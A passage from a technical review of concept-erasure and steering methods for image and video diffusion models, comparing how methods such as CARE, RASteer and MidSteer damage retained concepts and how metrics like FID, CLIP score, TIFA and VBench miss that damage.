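and to remove only r⊥. The clothed woman, 10w, has no component along r⊥ and stays exactly as she was. A naked woman might have the activation 10w + 5r, which equals 12w + 5r⊥, so the corrected edit leaves 12w. Plain projection at λ = 1 would have left 10w − 4r, with only 8.4 along w.

With this correction, the vector 12w still has a component of 4.8 along r, down from 9 before the edit but above the clothed woman's 4. If later layers detect nudity by that component, some nudity could survive the edit.

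The example assumes that each concept has one fixed direction, that activations are simple sums of such directions, and that the developer knows w exactly. It protects only one concept and covers only one layer at one denoising step. It also treats the part along w as a measure of how well the model can draw a woman, which may not be true in a real network.

### Correcting the direction with retained concepts

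Upman and colleagues apply this correction in a method called CARE. (Kim and colleagues use the same abbreviation for something else, the harmless concepts that erasure suppresses by accident.) CARE builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which edits the value vectors in cross-attention. AdaVD records the target's value vector, t, and removes the component along t from other value vectors that resemble it. CARE replaces t with

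d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where B is a matrix whose M rows are the value vectors of retained concepts, called anchors. Upman and colleagues use six anchors by default. BᵀB / M is large in directions that the anchors use heavily, so its inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in those directions.

γ controls how much the anchors affect d. When γ is very large, they have little effect, and CARE becomes plain removal of t. As γ approaches zero, d turns towards the part of t perpendicular to all the anchors, which is r⊥ in the worked example. If w is the only anchor in that example, full removal along d leaves about 9.5 of the clothed woman at γ = 1 and 9.95 at γ = 0.2, compared with 8.4 for plain projection.

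On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the correction usually reduced the damage. After AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.11 without CARE and 5.89 with it (lower means less change). The CLIP score for Bruce Lee also fell, from 20.67 to 18.42, so CARE erased him more thoroughly.

Other results were less favourable. When Upman and colleagues erased Melania Trump, the FID for Anne Hathaway rose from 6.52 to 6.85. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE left more of Mickey than AdaVD did. When they erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID improved from 8.56 to 7.42, but his CLIP score was 22.74 under CARE, compared with 27.25 under AdaVD and 27.30 for the base model. Upman and colleagues treat CLIP scores for retained concepts as secondary, but a fall of that size could mean that the pictures matched the prompt less well.

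CARE also depends on the choice of γ and anchors. At γ = 0.05 or 0.10, it barely erased Bruce Lee. Anchors too similar to him also weakened the erasure, because CARE then protected part of the target.

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to activation steering. They start from *CASteer* (2025), which steers cross-attention activations. When they used CASteer to erase Sonic, Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog. CASteer is meant to act only on activations that point towards the target, but in this test it acted on 65% of the activations for the retained concept and missed 21% of those for the target.

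Wu and colleagues also found that removing the shared part completely could leave the target recognisable, as the 4.8 in the worked example suggests. They therefore remove only a fraction 1 − o of it, where o is the squared length of the part of the target direction that lies in the space spanned by the retained concepts. In the worked example o is 0.4² = 0.16, so RASteer would remove 84% of the part of r that lies along w before steering with r.

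With the correction, erasing Snoopy did less damage to Mickey and removed Snoopy more thoroughly. The FID for Mickey (lower is better) fell from 171 to 82, and the share of Snoopy prompts on which a classifier still recognised Snoopy fell from 25.4% to 10.8%. The evidence that a partial correction works better than a full one is weaker. The 10.8% came from a partial correction, and a full one gave nearly the same result, 12.1%. For Van Gogh, the classifier recognised the style in 11.2% of pictures after a full correction and 32.9% after a partial one, although the CLIP score was better for the partial correction.

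*OrthoEraser* (2026) takes what it protects from a sparse autoencoder, using harmless features that are coupled to the sensitive ones.

### The smallest edit that removes a concept

CARE and RASteer protect concepts that the developer has listed. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for the edit that changes activations least overall, without such a list. They consider affine edits, which multiply an activation x by a matrix A and add a vector b. For erasure, an earlier method called LEACE had already solved the problem:

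minimise E‖Ax + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Ax + b, Z) = 0

E is the average over a sample of activations, and Z is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Zero covariance means that no linear predictor can use the edited activation to tell whether the concept was there. The solution is

A = I − W⁺(WΣ)(WΣ)⁺W and b = E[x] − A E[x]

where Σ is the covariance between x and Z, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated. LEACE in effect performs a projection in this rescaled space and then undoes the rescaling.

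Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection is the special case in which activations already have an average of zero, equal variation in every direction and no correlations. When activations don't meet these conditions, plain projection still brings the covariance to zero, but it may change the activations more than necessary.

MidSteer extends LEACE to replacing one concept with another. It keeps the same objective but changes the condition to

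Cov(Ax + b, Z₁) = Cov(x, Z₂)

where Z₁ marks the concept to remove and Z₂ its replacement. Without a replacement, the solution reduces to LEACE. The edit is optimal in a narrow sense, because it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any affine edit that meets the condition. That doesn't guarantee the smallest visible change, and a concept that is rare in the sample has little influence on the average.

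Gaintseva and colleagues tested replacement on SDXL by turning horses into motorcycles. They used 80 prompt templates with ten seeds each, and also generated cows, dogs, pigs and legislators, which should not have changed. They compared MidSteer with CASteer and with a version of LEACE adapted for swapping concepts, each at its default strength. The default is 2 for CASteer and LEACE, which corresponds to λ = 2 in the worked example, and 1 for MidSteer, which uses a different scale. FID compares the steered pictures with the base model's:

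| Method | Horse prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Cow FID | Dog FID | Pig FID | Legislator FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 28.6 | 18.9 | 24.6 |
| LEACE | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 | 20.8 | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 27.2 |

All three methods replaced the horses, but CASteer's plain steering changed the other animals most. The dogs still matched the word "dog" almost as well as before (66.1, down from 66.3), so steering altered the pictures without removing the dogs. The match score for cows, which look more like horses than dogs do, fell further, from 72.7 to 70.9.

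LEACE did almost as well as MidSteer on the animals, which suggests that most of the improvement came from accounting for the covariance of the activations. MidSteer's main advantage was on motorcycles, which it left unchanged. CASteer and LEACE swapped the two concepts in both directions and turned motorcycles into horses. For legislators, plain steering did the least damage.

MidSteer's advantage also shrank when Gaintseva and colleagues replaced violence with peace. At strengths that reduced the match to "violence" from 61.1 to between 52 and 53.4, the FID for pictures of anger was 83 with MidSteer, 82 with LEACE and 73 with CASteer. However, MidSteer's pictures matched "peace" better.

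### What the linear picture leaves out

In the worked example, each increase in λ takes the same amount from the woman, but real pictures can change much more suddenly. When Gaintseva and colleagues raised CASteer's strength from 2 to 3, the result for horses hardly changed, but the match between pictures from cow prompts and "cow" dropped from 70.9 to 52.4. Their match to "motorcycle" rose from 44.9 to 66.2, so the cows had largely become motorcycles. MidSteer did the same to cows when its strength rose from 1 to 3. This is probably because the layers after the edit are nonlinear, so an activation can move some way with little visible effect before those layers produce a different object.

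The example also covers only one denoising step, whereas steering usually acts at many. Each edit changes the latent that the next step starts from, so later activations may differ from those on which the developer measured the steering vector. *Steering Fields* (2026) argues that a fixed vector cannot suit every stage, from noise to rough structure to fine detail, and that steering with one can damage composition. Entanglement also changes between steps. Wang and colleagues estimated that 77% of the activations for "castle" overlapped with those of related concepts at step 10 of 50, but only 27% did at step 25. A correction that works late in generation could therefore be inadequate earlier, when the layout forms.

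Some concepts have no single direction. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used FLUX.1 to generate pictures for five stages of several attributes, such as ages from preteen to elderly. The activations for the middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the two ends. Steering along a curve fitted to all five stages brought the pictures closer to those the model generates when prompted directly, and FID fell from 47.9 to 28.6. These tests changed attributes instead of removing them, but erasing a concept that comes in degrees, such as violence, could pose the same problem, because a vector computed from battle scenes might fit a scuffle poorly.

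Wang and colleagues do without directions and treat a concept as a region, made up of the activations from every prompt that leads the model to draw it. If a horse prompt and a donkey prompt produce the same activation, an edit that depends only on that activation must treat them alike, whichever direction it uses. Let κ be the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts. Wang and colleagues derive the bound

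average change to other concepts' activations ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. The more thorough the erasure and the greater the overlap, the more the other activations must change.

The proof assumes that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because that region includes the part shared with other concepts. The bound also concerns activations, and changing them does not always spoil the image.

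On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wang and colleagues estimated κ at 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs. With STEREO, a fine-tuning method built to resist attacks, damage to related concepts rose steadily with κ across five targets. But their estimate counts activations as shared when they are only close together, so a more precise edit might still separate them. The related concepts for "dog" also include "puppy" and "labrador", which a model that has forgotten dogs should not draw either, so some of the damage Wang and colleagues count is an intended effect of erasure.

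## How is damage measured, and what do the measures miss?

The amount of damage a researcher reports depends on what they count as damage and how they measure it. If an altered model can no longer draw labradors, a researcher who counts that loss as damage will report more damage than one who doesn't. The same model can also look almost intact on one measure and badly damaged on another. Some measures compare one large set of pictures with another. Others check each picture against its prompt, or against the base model's picture for the same prompt and seed. Video measures also compare the frames of a clip with each other.

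### Comparing sets of pictures

FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance. An image classifier called Inception v3 turns each picture into a vector, and FID compares the vectors from two sets of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. FID is zero when both sets have the same average and covariance. It rises when many pictures become blurred or distorted, or when the pictures lose variety.

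FID does not measure whether images match their prompts. If an altered model drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt, the full set could contain the same images as before, leaving FID unchanged.

FID also depends on the reference set. Many researchers compare generated pictures with real photographs, so an altered model can score better than its base model. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares pictures from before and after erasure, so harmless changes also raise FID. The number of pictures matters too, because small samples inflate FID. Values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same reference set, prompts and number of pictures.

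The choice of prompts can hide most of the damage. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, including MACE and their own, SPEED. MACE's FID was 42.62 on everyday COCO captions and 105.97 on prompts for Mickey Mouse, while SPEED's was 19.95 and 23.41. MACE's CLIP score on the COCO captions was 26.09, close to the base model's 26.53, so a tester who relied on that score alone would have missed the damage to Mickey.

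**CMMD.** Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, reject FID for testing concept erasure. Inception v3 learned from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and they argue that this makes FID unsuitable for prompts unlike the COCO captions. They use CMMD (CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy) instead, which takes its vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

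CMMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ come from one set of pictures and y and y′ from the other. The function k is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. If the sets differ, pictures resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, and CMMD rises. Fuchi and Takagi also chose it because it gives stable results with few pictures, which lets them use 1,000 captions instead of the usual 30,000. Like FID, however, CMMD ignores which picture belongs to which prompt.

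Fuchi and Takagi used CMMD in EraseEval, a test that they ran on 11 erasure methods and 18 target concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. EraseEval combines four scores between 0 and 1 by taking their geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Two of the scores measure retention on COCO captions. One shows how much of the base model's CLIP score remains, and the other is

1 − (new CMMD − base CMMD) / base CMMD

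with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1.

When the methods erased objects, nine of the 11 scored at least 0.96 on the CLIP measure and 0.94 on the CMMD measure. SPM scored 0.98 and 0.81. Only SDD did badly, with 0.37 and 0, and the score of 0 means that its CMMD at least doubled. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the two measures do not effectively separate the methods, and that every method except SDD has little effect on other concepts. The first conclusion weakens the second, because a high score is poor evidence that a method has done no damage if the measure detects only severe damage.

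### Checking pictures against prompts

The CLIP score compares a picture with its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is usually

CLIP score = 100 × cosine(picture vector, prompt vector)

The score falls when a picture loses its main subject or no longer has much to do with the prompt. It is much less sensitive to the number of objects, which object has which colour, and how the objects relate to each other.

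CLIP scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. The base model Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31.3 on COCO captions in some of the papers discussed earlier but 26.5 in *SPEED*, probably because the researchers used different versions of CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains a CLIP text encoder, so Fuchi and Takagi chose a different one for their tests.

Researchers usually treat a low CLIP score on prompts for the target concept as a success. Li and colleagues argue that once the target is gone, an even lower score usually indicates over-erasure. For example, an ordinary dog still matches a prompt for Snoopy better than an empty room does. Their results only partly support this. RECE had the lowest CLIP score for Snoopy, 18.38, but did far less damage to images of Mickey (FID 26.63) than MACE, which scored 20.90 for Snoopy.

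A more detailed check is to ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, whether each part of the prompt appears. For "three black dogs on a sofa", the questions might be whether there are dogs, whether there are three, whether they are black and whether they are on a sofa. The score is then

share correct = correct answers / all questions

The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about two thirds of them yes/no and the rest multiple choice. It can detect a missing object or a wrong colour that hardly affects the CLIP score. However, its questions cover only what the prompt mentions, so it can miss distorted hands or a loss of variety.

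### How much damage do FID and CLIP scores hide?

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the developers of 12 safety methods measured retention. Eleven reported FID and 11 reported CLIP scores. The paper then compares eight published methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same number of denoising steps, guidance scale and random seed for each.

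They measured FID and CLIP score on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions. For TIFA, they generated one image per prompt and had the vision-language model Qwen-3-32B answer TIFA's questions about it. They also used GenEval, which has 553 prompts and checks for objects, colours and counts. To measure safety, they calculated the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over five prompt sets. Four of those sets were written to get around safety measures.

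The methods included DES, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, which all retrain the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones. Yousaf and colleagues also tested their own method, SAGE, which adds two terms to DES.

| Method | Unsafe prompts that still work | TIFA | GenEval | CLIP score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.6% | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 |
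| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |

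DES is the clearest example of damage that FID and CLIP score miss. Its FID was better than the base model's and its CLIP score was only one point lower, but its TIFA score fell by 6.2%. On questions about food, its TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. FID can also rank methods wrongly. Safe Latent Diffusion had a worse FID than AdvUnlearn, but its TIFA score fell by only 3.1%, compared with 17.3% for AdvUnlearn.

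The case against the CLIP score is weaker, because it ranked the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between Safe Latent Diffusion and DES. On average, CLIP scores reflected the loss but understated it, because even an unrelated picture usually scores well above zero. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell by about 10%, and Safe-CLIP's by 16%, compared with 21% on TIFA.

CLIP scores can be more misleading for single pictures. In some of Yousaf and colleagues' examples, the altered model got the colour of a beak or the number of vases wrong, but its picture still scored higher than the base model's correct one. They also found that DES's CLIP score was about the same for every category of prompt, even though food had lost far more on TIFA than other categories. But this compares categories only after the intervention, so the CLIP score for food may have fallen too.

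The detailed tests sometimes ranked methods differently. AdvUnlearn lost about twice as much as STEREO on TIFA but about half as much on GenEval. Prompt length also mattered. Yousaf and colleagues gave several models 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words and had GPT-4o judge the pictures. The base model scored 56.1, while DES scored 44.5 (21% lower) and SAGE scored 53.0 (6% lower).

**A measure that needs no pictures.** Yousaf and colleagues trace part of the damage to the text encoder, whose vectors for different harmless prompts had moved closer together. They measure the spread of these vectors as

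S = average of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the vector for prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average vector. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of the base model's, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 0.72. A second measure shows how far each prompt's nearest neighbours stay the same. Across the categories of prompt in DES, a greater loss on either measure went with a greater fall in TIFA score.

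SAGE provides stronger evidence that the spread matters, because it changes the training to protect the spread. Adding a term for spread to DES raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a term for neighbours instead raised it to 76.0, and using both terms raised it to 75.4. The text encoder cannot be the whole explanation, however, because MACE edits the denoising network instead and its TIFA score still fell by 18%.

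All these results come from an old model. Yousaf and colleagues also tested SAGE on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the TIFA score fell by 3.4 points, from 79.1 to 75.7, compared with 0.9 points on version 1.4. A method that limits damage on one model may therefore not limit it as well on another.

### Comparing pictures with the base model's

Paired measures compare the base and altered models' pictures for the same prompt and seed. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows:

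SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

For each window, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical pictures. SSIM drops sharply if an object moves slightly, even if the object looks the same.

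LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts at several layers:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average of ‖w ⊙ (fₓ − fᵧ)‖²

LPIPS compares features fₓ and fᵧ from the same position in the two pictures. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplication by the weights w, which researchers fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means no difference. Small shifts and changes in texture affect LPIPS less than SSIM, but a new layout still produces a high LPIPS score.

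DINOv2 similarity is the cosine between two vectors from DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels:

DINOv2 similarity = cosine(D(x), D(y))

Each vector describes a whole picture, so the similarity depends more on what the picture shows than on exact positions. It should stay fairly high if a man moves from one side of a mirror to the other, and fall if he disappears. For the same reason, it can stay high when a small object is missing or the number of objects is wrong.

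Paired similarity is misleading when the prompt asks for the target concept, because any method that removes the concept loses some similarity, as ESD did on nudity prompts. A method that does nothing gets a perfect score.

An average similarity score can hide whether a method removed the target and how much of each scene it kept. Suppose one method leaves the images for half of the unsafe prompts unchanged, with a similarity of 1, and ruins the scenes in the other half, with a similarity of 0.4. Another method removes the target from every image and keeps most of each scene, with a similarity of 0.7. Both methods average 0.7, although only the second works as intended.

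EraseEval deals with this by checking whether the target is still there. One of its scores uses prompts that suggest the target without naming it, such as a description of a swirling starry night for Van Gogh. It is

score = λ × cosine(base picture, new picture)

Here λ, which is unrelated to steering strength, is 0 if the target still appears and 1 if it doesn't, so a method gets no credit for doing nothing. But a low average can mean either that the target often still appeared or that the images changed a lot.

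A badly damaged model can also score well on this check, because a model that has largely stopped drawing what users ask for will also rarely draw in the style of Van Gogh. When Fuchi and Takagi erased artistic styles, SDD had the highest score of all 11 methods, at 0.58, compared with 0.18 for ESD. But SDD kept only about a third of the base model's CLIP score on everyday captions.

Neutralised prompts contain nothing to remove, so similarity measured on these prompts does not penalise successful removal. A method that does nothing still scores 1, so the tester also needs to measure the erasure rate on the original prompts.

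Tests on neutralised prompts can also miss damage, because some methods intervene only when they detect the target concept. Such a method could leave the output for every neutralised prompt unchanged and still replace the whole scene when a prompt mentions nudity. To detect this, a tester has to generate from the original prompt and check that its legitimate parts still appear.

### Measures for video

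FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) uses the same formula as FID, but its vectors come from a network that processes whole clips, so they capture motion as well as appearance. It can detect widespread jerkiness or distortion but, like FID, does not check whether the output matches the prompt. In *VBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) criticise FVD for reducing video quality to a single number and for disagreeing with human judgement. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) likewise considers FID, FVD and CLIP similarity too limited to assess a video model overall.

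VBench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, instead gives separate scores for 16 aspects of a video. Four of them matter most for temporal coherence:

| Measure | How it works | Score for a frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Compares each frame's DINO vector with those of the first and previous frames | 1 |
| Background consistency | Does the same with CLIP vectors | 1 |
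| Motion smoothness | Drops every second frame, has another model fill the gaps, and compares the result with the dropped frames | About 1 |
| Dynamic degree | Gives the share of clips in which the strongest movement passes a threshold | 0 |

The formula for subject consistency in a clip of T frames is

S = 1/(T − 1) × Σ from t = 2 to T of ½(d₁ · dₜ + dₜ₋₁ · dₜ)

where dₜ is the DINO vector of frame t, scaled to length 1. In a frozen clip, all the vectors are the same, so every product is 1 and S = 1. A method that turned a dance into a still photograph would therefore get a perfect score.

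The formula doesn't include the prompt either. Suppose that a dancer disappears after the second of five frames, and that frames with and without her have a similarity of 0.5. The four terms are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so S = 0.75. If the method removes her from every frame and leaves a motionless empty room, S rises to 1. A method can thus get a higher consistency score by removing the subject completely. Despite their names, both consistency measures also use whole frames, so neither isolates the subject from the background.

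Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree to expose the problem with still clips. Among the four models they tested, VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (90%) and the lowest subject consistency (86%), while CogVideo had the lowest dynamic degree (42%) and the highest subject consistency (92%). The researchers suggest that a model can "cheat" by generating fairly static scenes.

Dynamic degree can also count a fault as motion. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) steers video models to improve their quality, not to remove a concept. For the prompt "a surfboard and a tennis racket", the unsteered model generated a racket that vanished in the early frames and later returned along with a second, green one. Dynamic degree counted these changes as motion and classed the clip as dynamic. Steering fixed the fault by keeping one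 racket in view throughout, but this lowered the score because the clip then counted as static.

In the same way, an intervention that made objects flicker could raise dynamic degree while ruining the clip. A fall in the score is also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues' steering of the model Wan2.1 raised subject consistency from 94.6% to 95.0% and lowered dynamic degree from 45.2% to 43.6%. Some of that fall may come from fewer faults, but they acknowledge that their method may also weaken subtle motion.

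They therefore also used Fréchet Video Motion Distance (FVMD), which tracks points through each clip and compares the distributions of their velocities and accelerations with those in real videos. FVMD is more specific to motion than FVD, but it still compares whole sets of clips, so it cannot show whether a particular dancer performed the requested movement.

Other VBench scores do involve the prompt, including whether the requested object appears and whether a person performs the requested action. Huang and colleagues compared all 16 scores with people's preferences and found high correlations. But they tested only four ordinary video models, which doesn't establish that the scores detect damage from concept removal. *VBench++* (2024) later extended the benchmark to cover trustworthiness.

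### Errors by automated judges

Most of these tests use another model, the judge, to recognise what a picture shows. If the judge's mistakes are random, they make differences look smaller. For example, if it answers 10% of yes/no questions wrongly and the true share of correct details falls from 90% to 80%, the measured share falls only from 82% to 74%. Mistakes that depend on the picture are more serious, because the judge may misread the altered model's pictures more often than the base model's.

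Yousaf and colleagues replaced TIFA's original judge, BLIP-2, with the newer Qwen model, but they don't report checking its answers against people's. Guessing the answers to all of TIFA's yes/no questions would give a score of about 33 from those questions alone, so a picture with a low score may be worse than the score makes it seem.

Fuchi and Takagi found that a captioning model may describe things that aren't in the image, so EraseEval counts the target as present only if a separate detector also finds it. This reduces false alarms but misses more targets that are visible. If each model independently recognised 90% of visible targets, both would recognise only 81%, and the test would wrongly count the other 19% as erased. Some of the captioning model's answers also failed to follow instructions, and Fuchi and Takagi warn that safety training can stop such a model from responding as expected.

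On prompts that name the target, EraseEval compares captions of the base and altered models' pictures, again giving zero if the target is still there. SDD scored about 0.94 for each of the four kinds of target, even though its pictures for everyday captions were poor. The text encoder probably gives fairly high similarity even to captions with quite different meanings, so the score is a weak measure of how much of the scene survived.

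Safety classifiers also give different results. Yousaf and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn with 310 specially written prompts, generated two images for each, and ran three classifiers on the images. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged the most as unsafe, 6.8%, while the other two flagged 2.6% and 3.2%. On the base model's images, the safety checker flagged the fewest, 84.5%, while the others flagged 94.2% and 95.5%. The choice of classifier alone could therefore change how much unsafe content a method appeared to remove.

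## How much do other subjects suffer?

Erasing one concept usually makes a model worse at drawing others, and the concepts most like the target tend to degrade most. FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions often miss this, so several benchmarks test whether the model still draws other subjects when prompted for them by name. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) treats preserving related concepts and preserving unrelated ones as separate goals.

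### Everyday objects

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEE for *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It covers 79 everyday objects, such as cars, cups and couches. Each prompt names one object and adds at most one size, one colour and one material, with three options for each, so prompts range from "car" to "small red wooden car". This gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They erased objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods and generated four images per prompt, using the same seeds for the base and altered models.

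If the target is "cup", the altered model should stop drawing cups of every size, colour and material, but it should still draw the other 78 objects in all their versions. Saha and colleagues checked the images with a CLIP classifier and three vision-language models. The CLIP results were as follows:

| Method | Target still recognised | Other objects recognised | Target's attribute on another object |
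|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

After erasure with UCE, the model failed on about a third of the prompts it should still have handled. It failed on nearly half after erasure with ESD or with SPM, which trains a small adapter for each target. The figures were similar across the three vision-language models. Saha and colleagues also ran four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, where CLIP accuracy on the other objects was within one percentage point of the figures above.

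Methods that did more damage to other objects did not always erase the target more thoroughly. SPM erased the least of the target and did the most harm to other objects, while RECE erased more of the target than UCE but preserved other objects less well.

Subjects closer to the erased concept suffered more harm. Saha and colleagues measured closeness by the similarity between two prompts' CLIP text embeddings and by the number of attributes that would have to change to turn one prompt into the other. Erasing "cup" reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% across the four methods compared, and erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair. These results are consistent with similar concepts overlapping inside the model.

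The overall size of the loss is harder to explain. Most of the 78 other objects have little to do with any one target, so averages of 53% to 67% imply that many unrelated objects suffered too. Yet when Gandikota and colleagues erased French horns with UCE, a classifier recognised other objects as often as before. SEE uses much stranger prompts because it pairs every object with every material, including rubber giraffes and wooden bananas. An altered model may be especially bad at generating such combinations. The base model's 92% is also surprisingly high for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which often gets attributes wrong, so the checkers may have accepted some incorrect images. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of closeness than for the exact size of the average loss.

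Erased objects also reappeared often when a prompt added an attribute or named a narrower category.

### Attributes that move to another object

The last column of the table measures attribute leakage, in which a word that describes the target changes a different object instead. Saha and colleagues used prompts that combine a target and its attribute with an object to preserve, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". A model with the concept "couch" removed should still draw an ordinary potted plant, but in one of their examples it drew a blue one.

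The base model already leaked attributes in 35% of cases, and erasure added between 17 and 26 percentage points. A check that only looks for a plant in the image would miss this fault, because it would also accept a plant that had wrongly turned blue.

One likely reason is that the methods suppress "couch" but leave "blue" in the prompt with nothing to describe. Attention maps support this explanation. For a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, the base model's attention for "wooden" fell on the bench. After "bench" was erased, it moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. Size words leaked most, but the checkers may have misjudged some of those cases, because it is hard to tell whether a donut is "large" without another object for comparison.

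Saha and colleagues also looked at the attention map for the target's own word. In an unmodified model, this map is usually concentrated on the object if it appears and spread out if it doesn't. After erasure they found the reverse, with attention staying concentrated when the target was removed and scattering over irrelevant areas, such as the background, when it still appeared. Across the six methods, more failed erasure went with more scattered attention.

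A failed erasure may therefore still disturb the picture, because the word now affects areas it did not before. Saha and colleagues did not measure whether those areas looked worse, and a correlation across six methods cannot show whether scattered attention causes the failures.

### Close relatives

SEE's objects are mostly unrelated. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the concepts most at risk. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts arranged in groups. Each group contains a target, synonyms and close relatives the model should keep. They used a language model and the ImageNet category tree to find relatives, and dropped concepts existing models could not draw well. Each remaining concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt.

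They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Receler, which adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the relative:

| Relation to the target | Example (target, relative) | Base model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | cat, tiger | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
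| Often paired with it | lock, key | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| In the same narrow category | goldfish, guppy | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Artist with a similar style | Degas, Cassatt | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |

Amara and colleagues call the third group "subset-superset", although a guppy is not a kind of goldfish. That group and the artists lost the most, an average of more than 35 percentage points each across these three methods, compared with about 20 for objects that look similar. The artists started with lower scores, so they lost about half of their original score. However, similar painters are hard to tell apart, and a slight change of style could be enough for CLIP to classify an image as another painter's work.

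Erasing a concept can also harm paired objects that don't look like it. A key looks little like a lock, but recognition of keys fell from 98% to 30% after Receler erased "lock", and to 50% after MACE did.

UCE did much less damage, keeping 82.7% for similar-looking objects, 86.1% for pairs and 61.0% for artists. But it also erased less. In the similar-looking group, CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8% to 16% for the three methods in the table.

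The damage also varies widely between related subjects, which average scores don't show. Models still drew recognisable tigers 99% of the time after AdvUnlearn erased "cat", but only 27% of the time after Receler did. When UCE erased "goat", the score for sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while with AdvUnlearn it was 95%. A developer therefore cannot tell from a method's average score which related subjects it will damage, and even a method that generally does little damage can leave a model unable to draw a common animal reliably.

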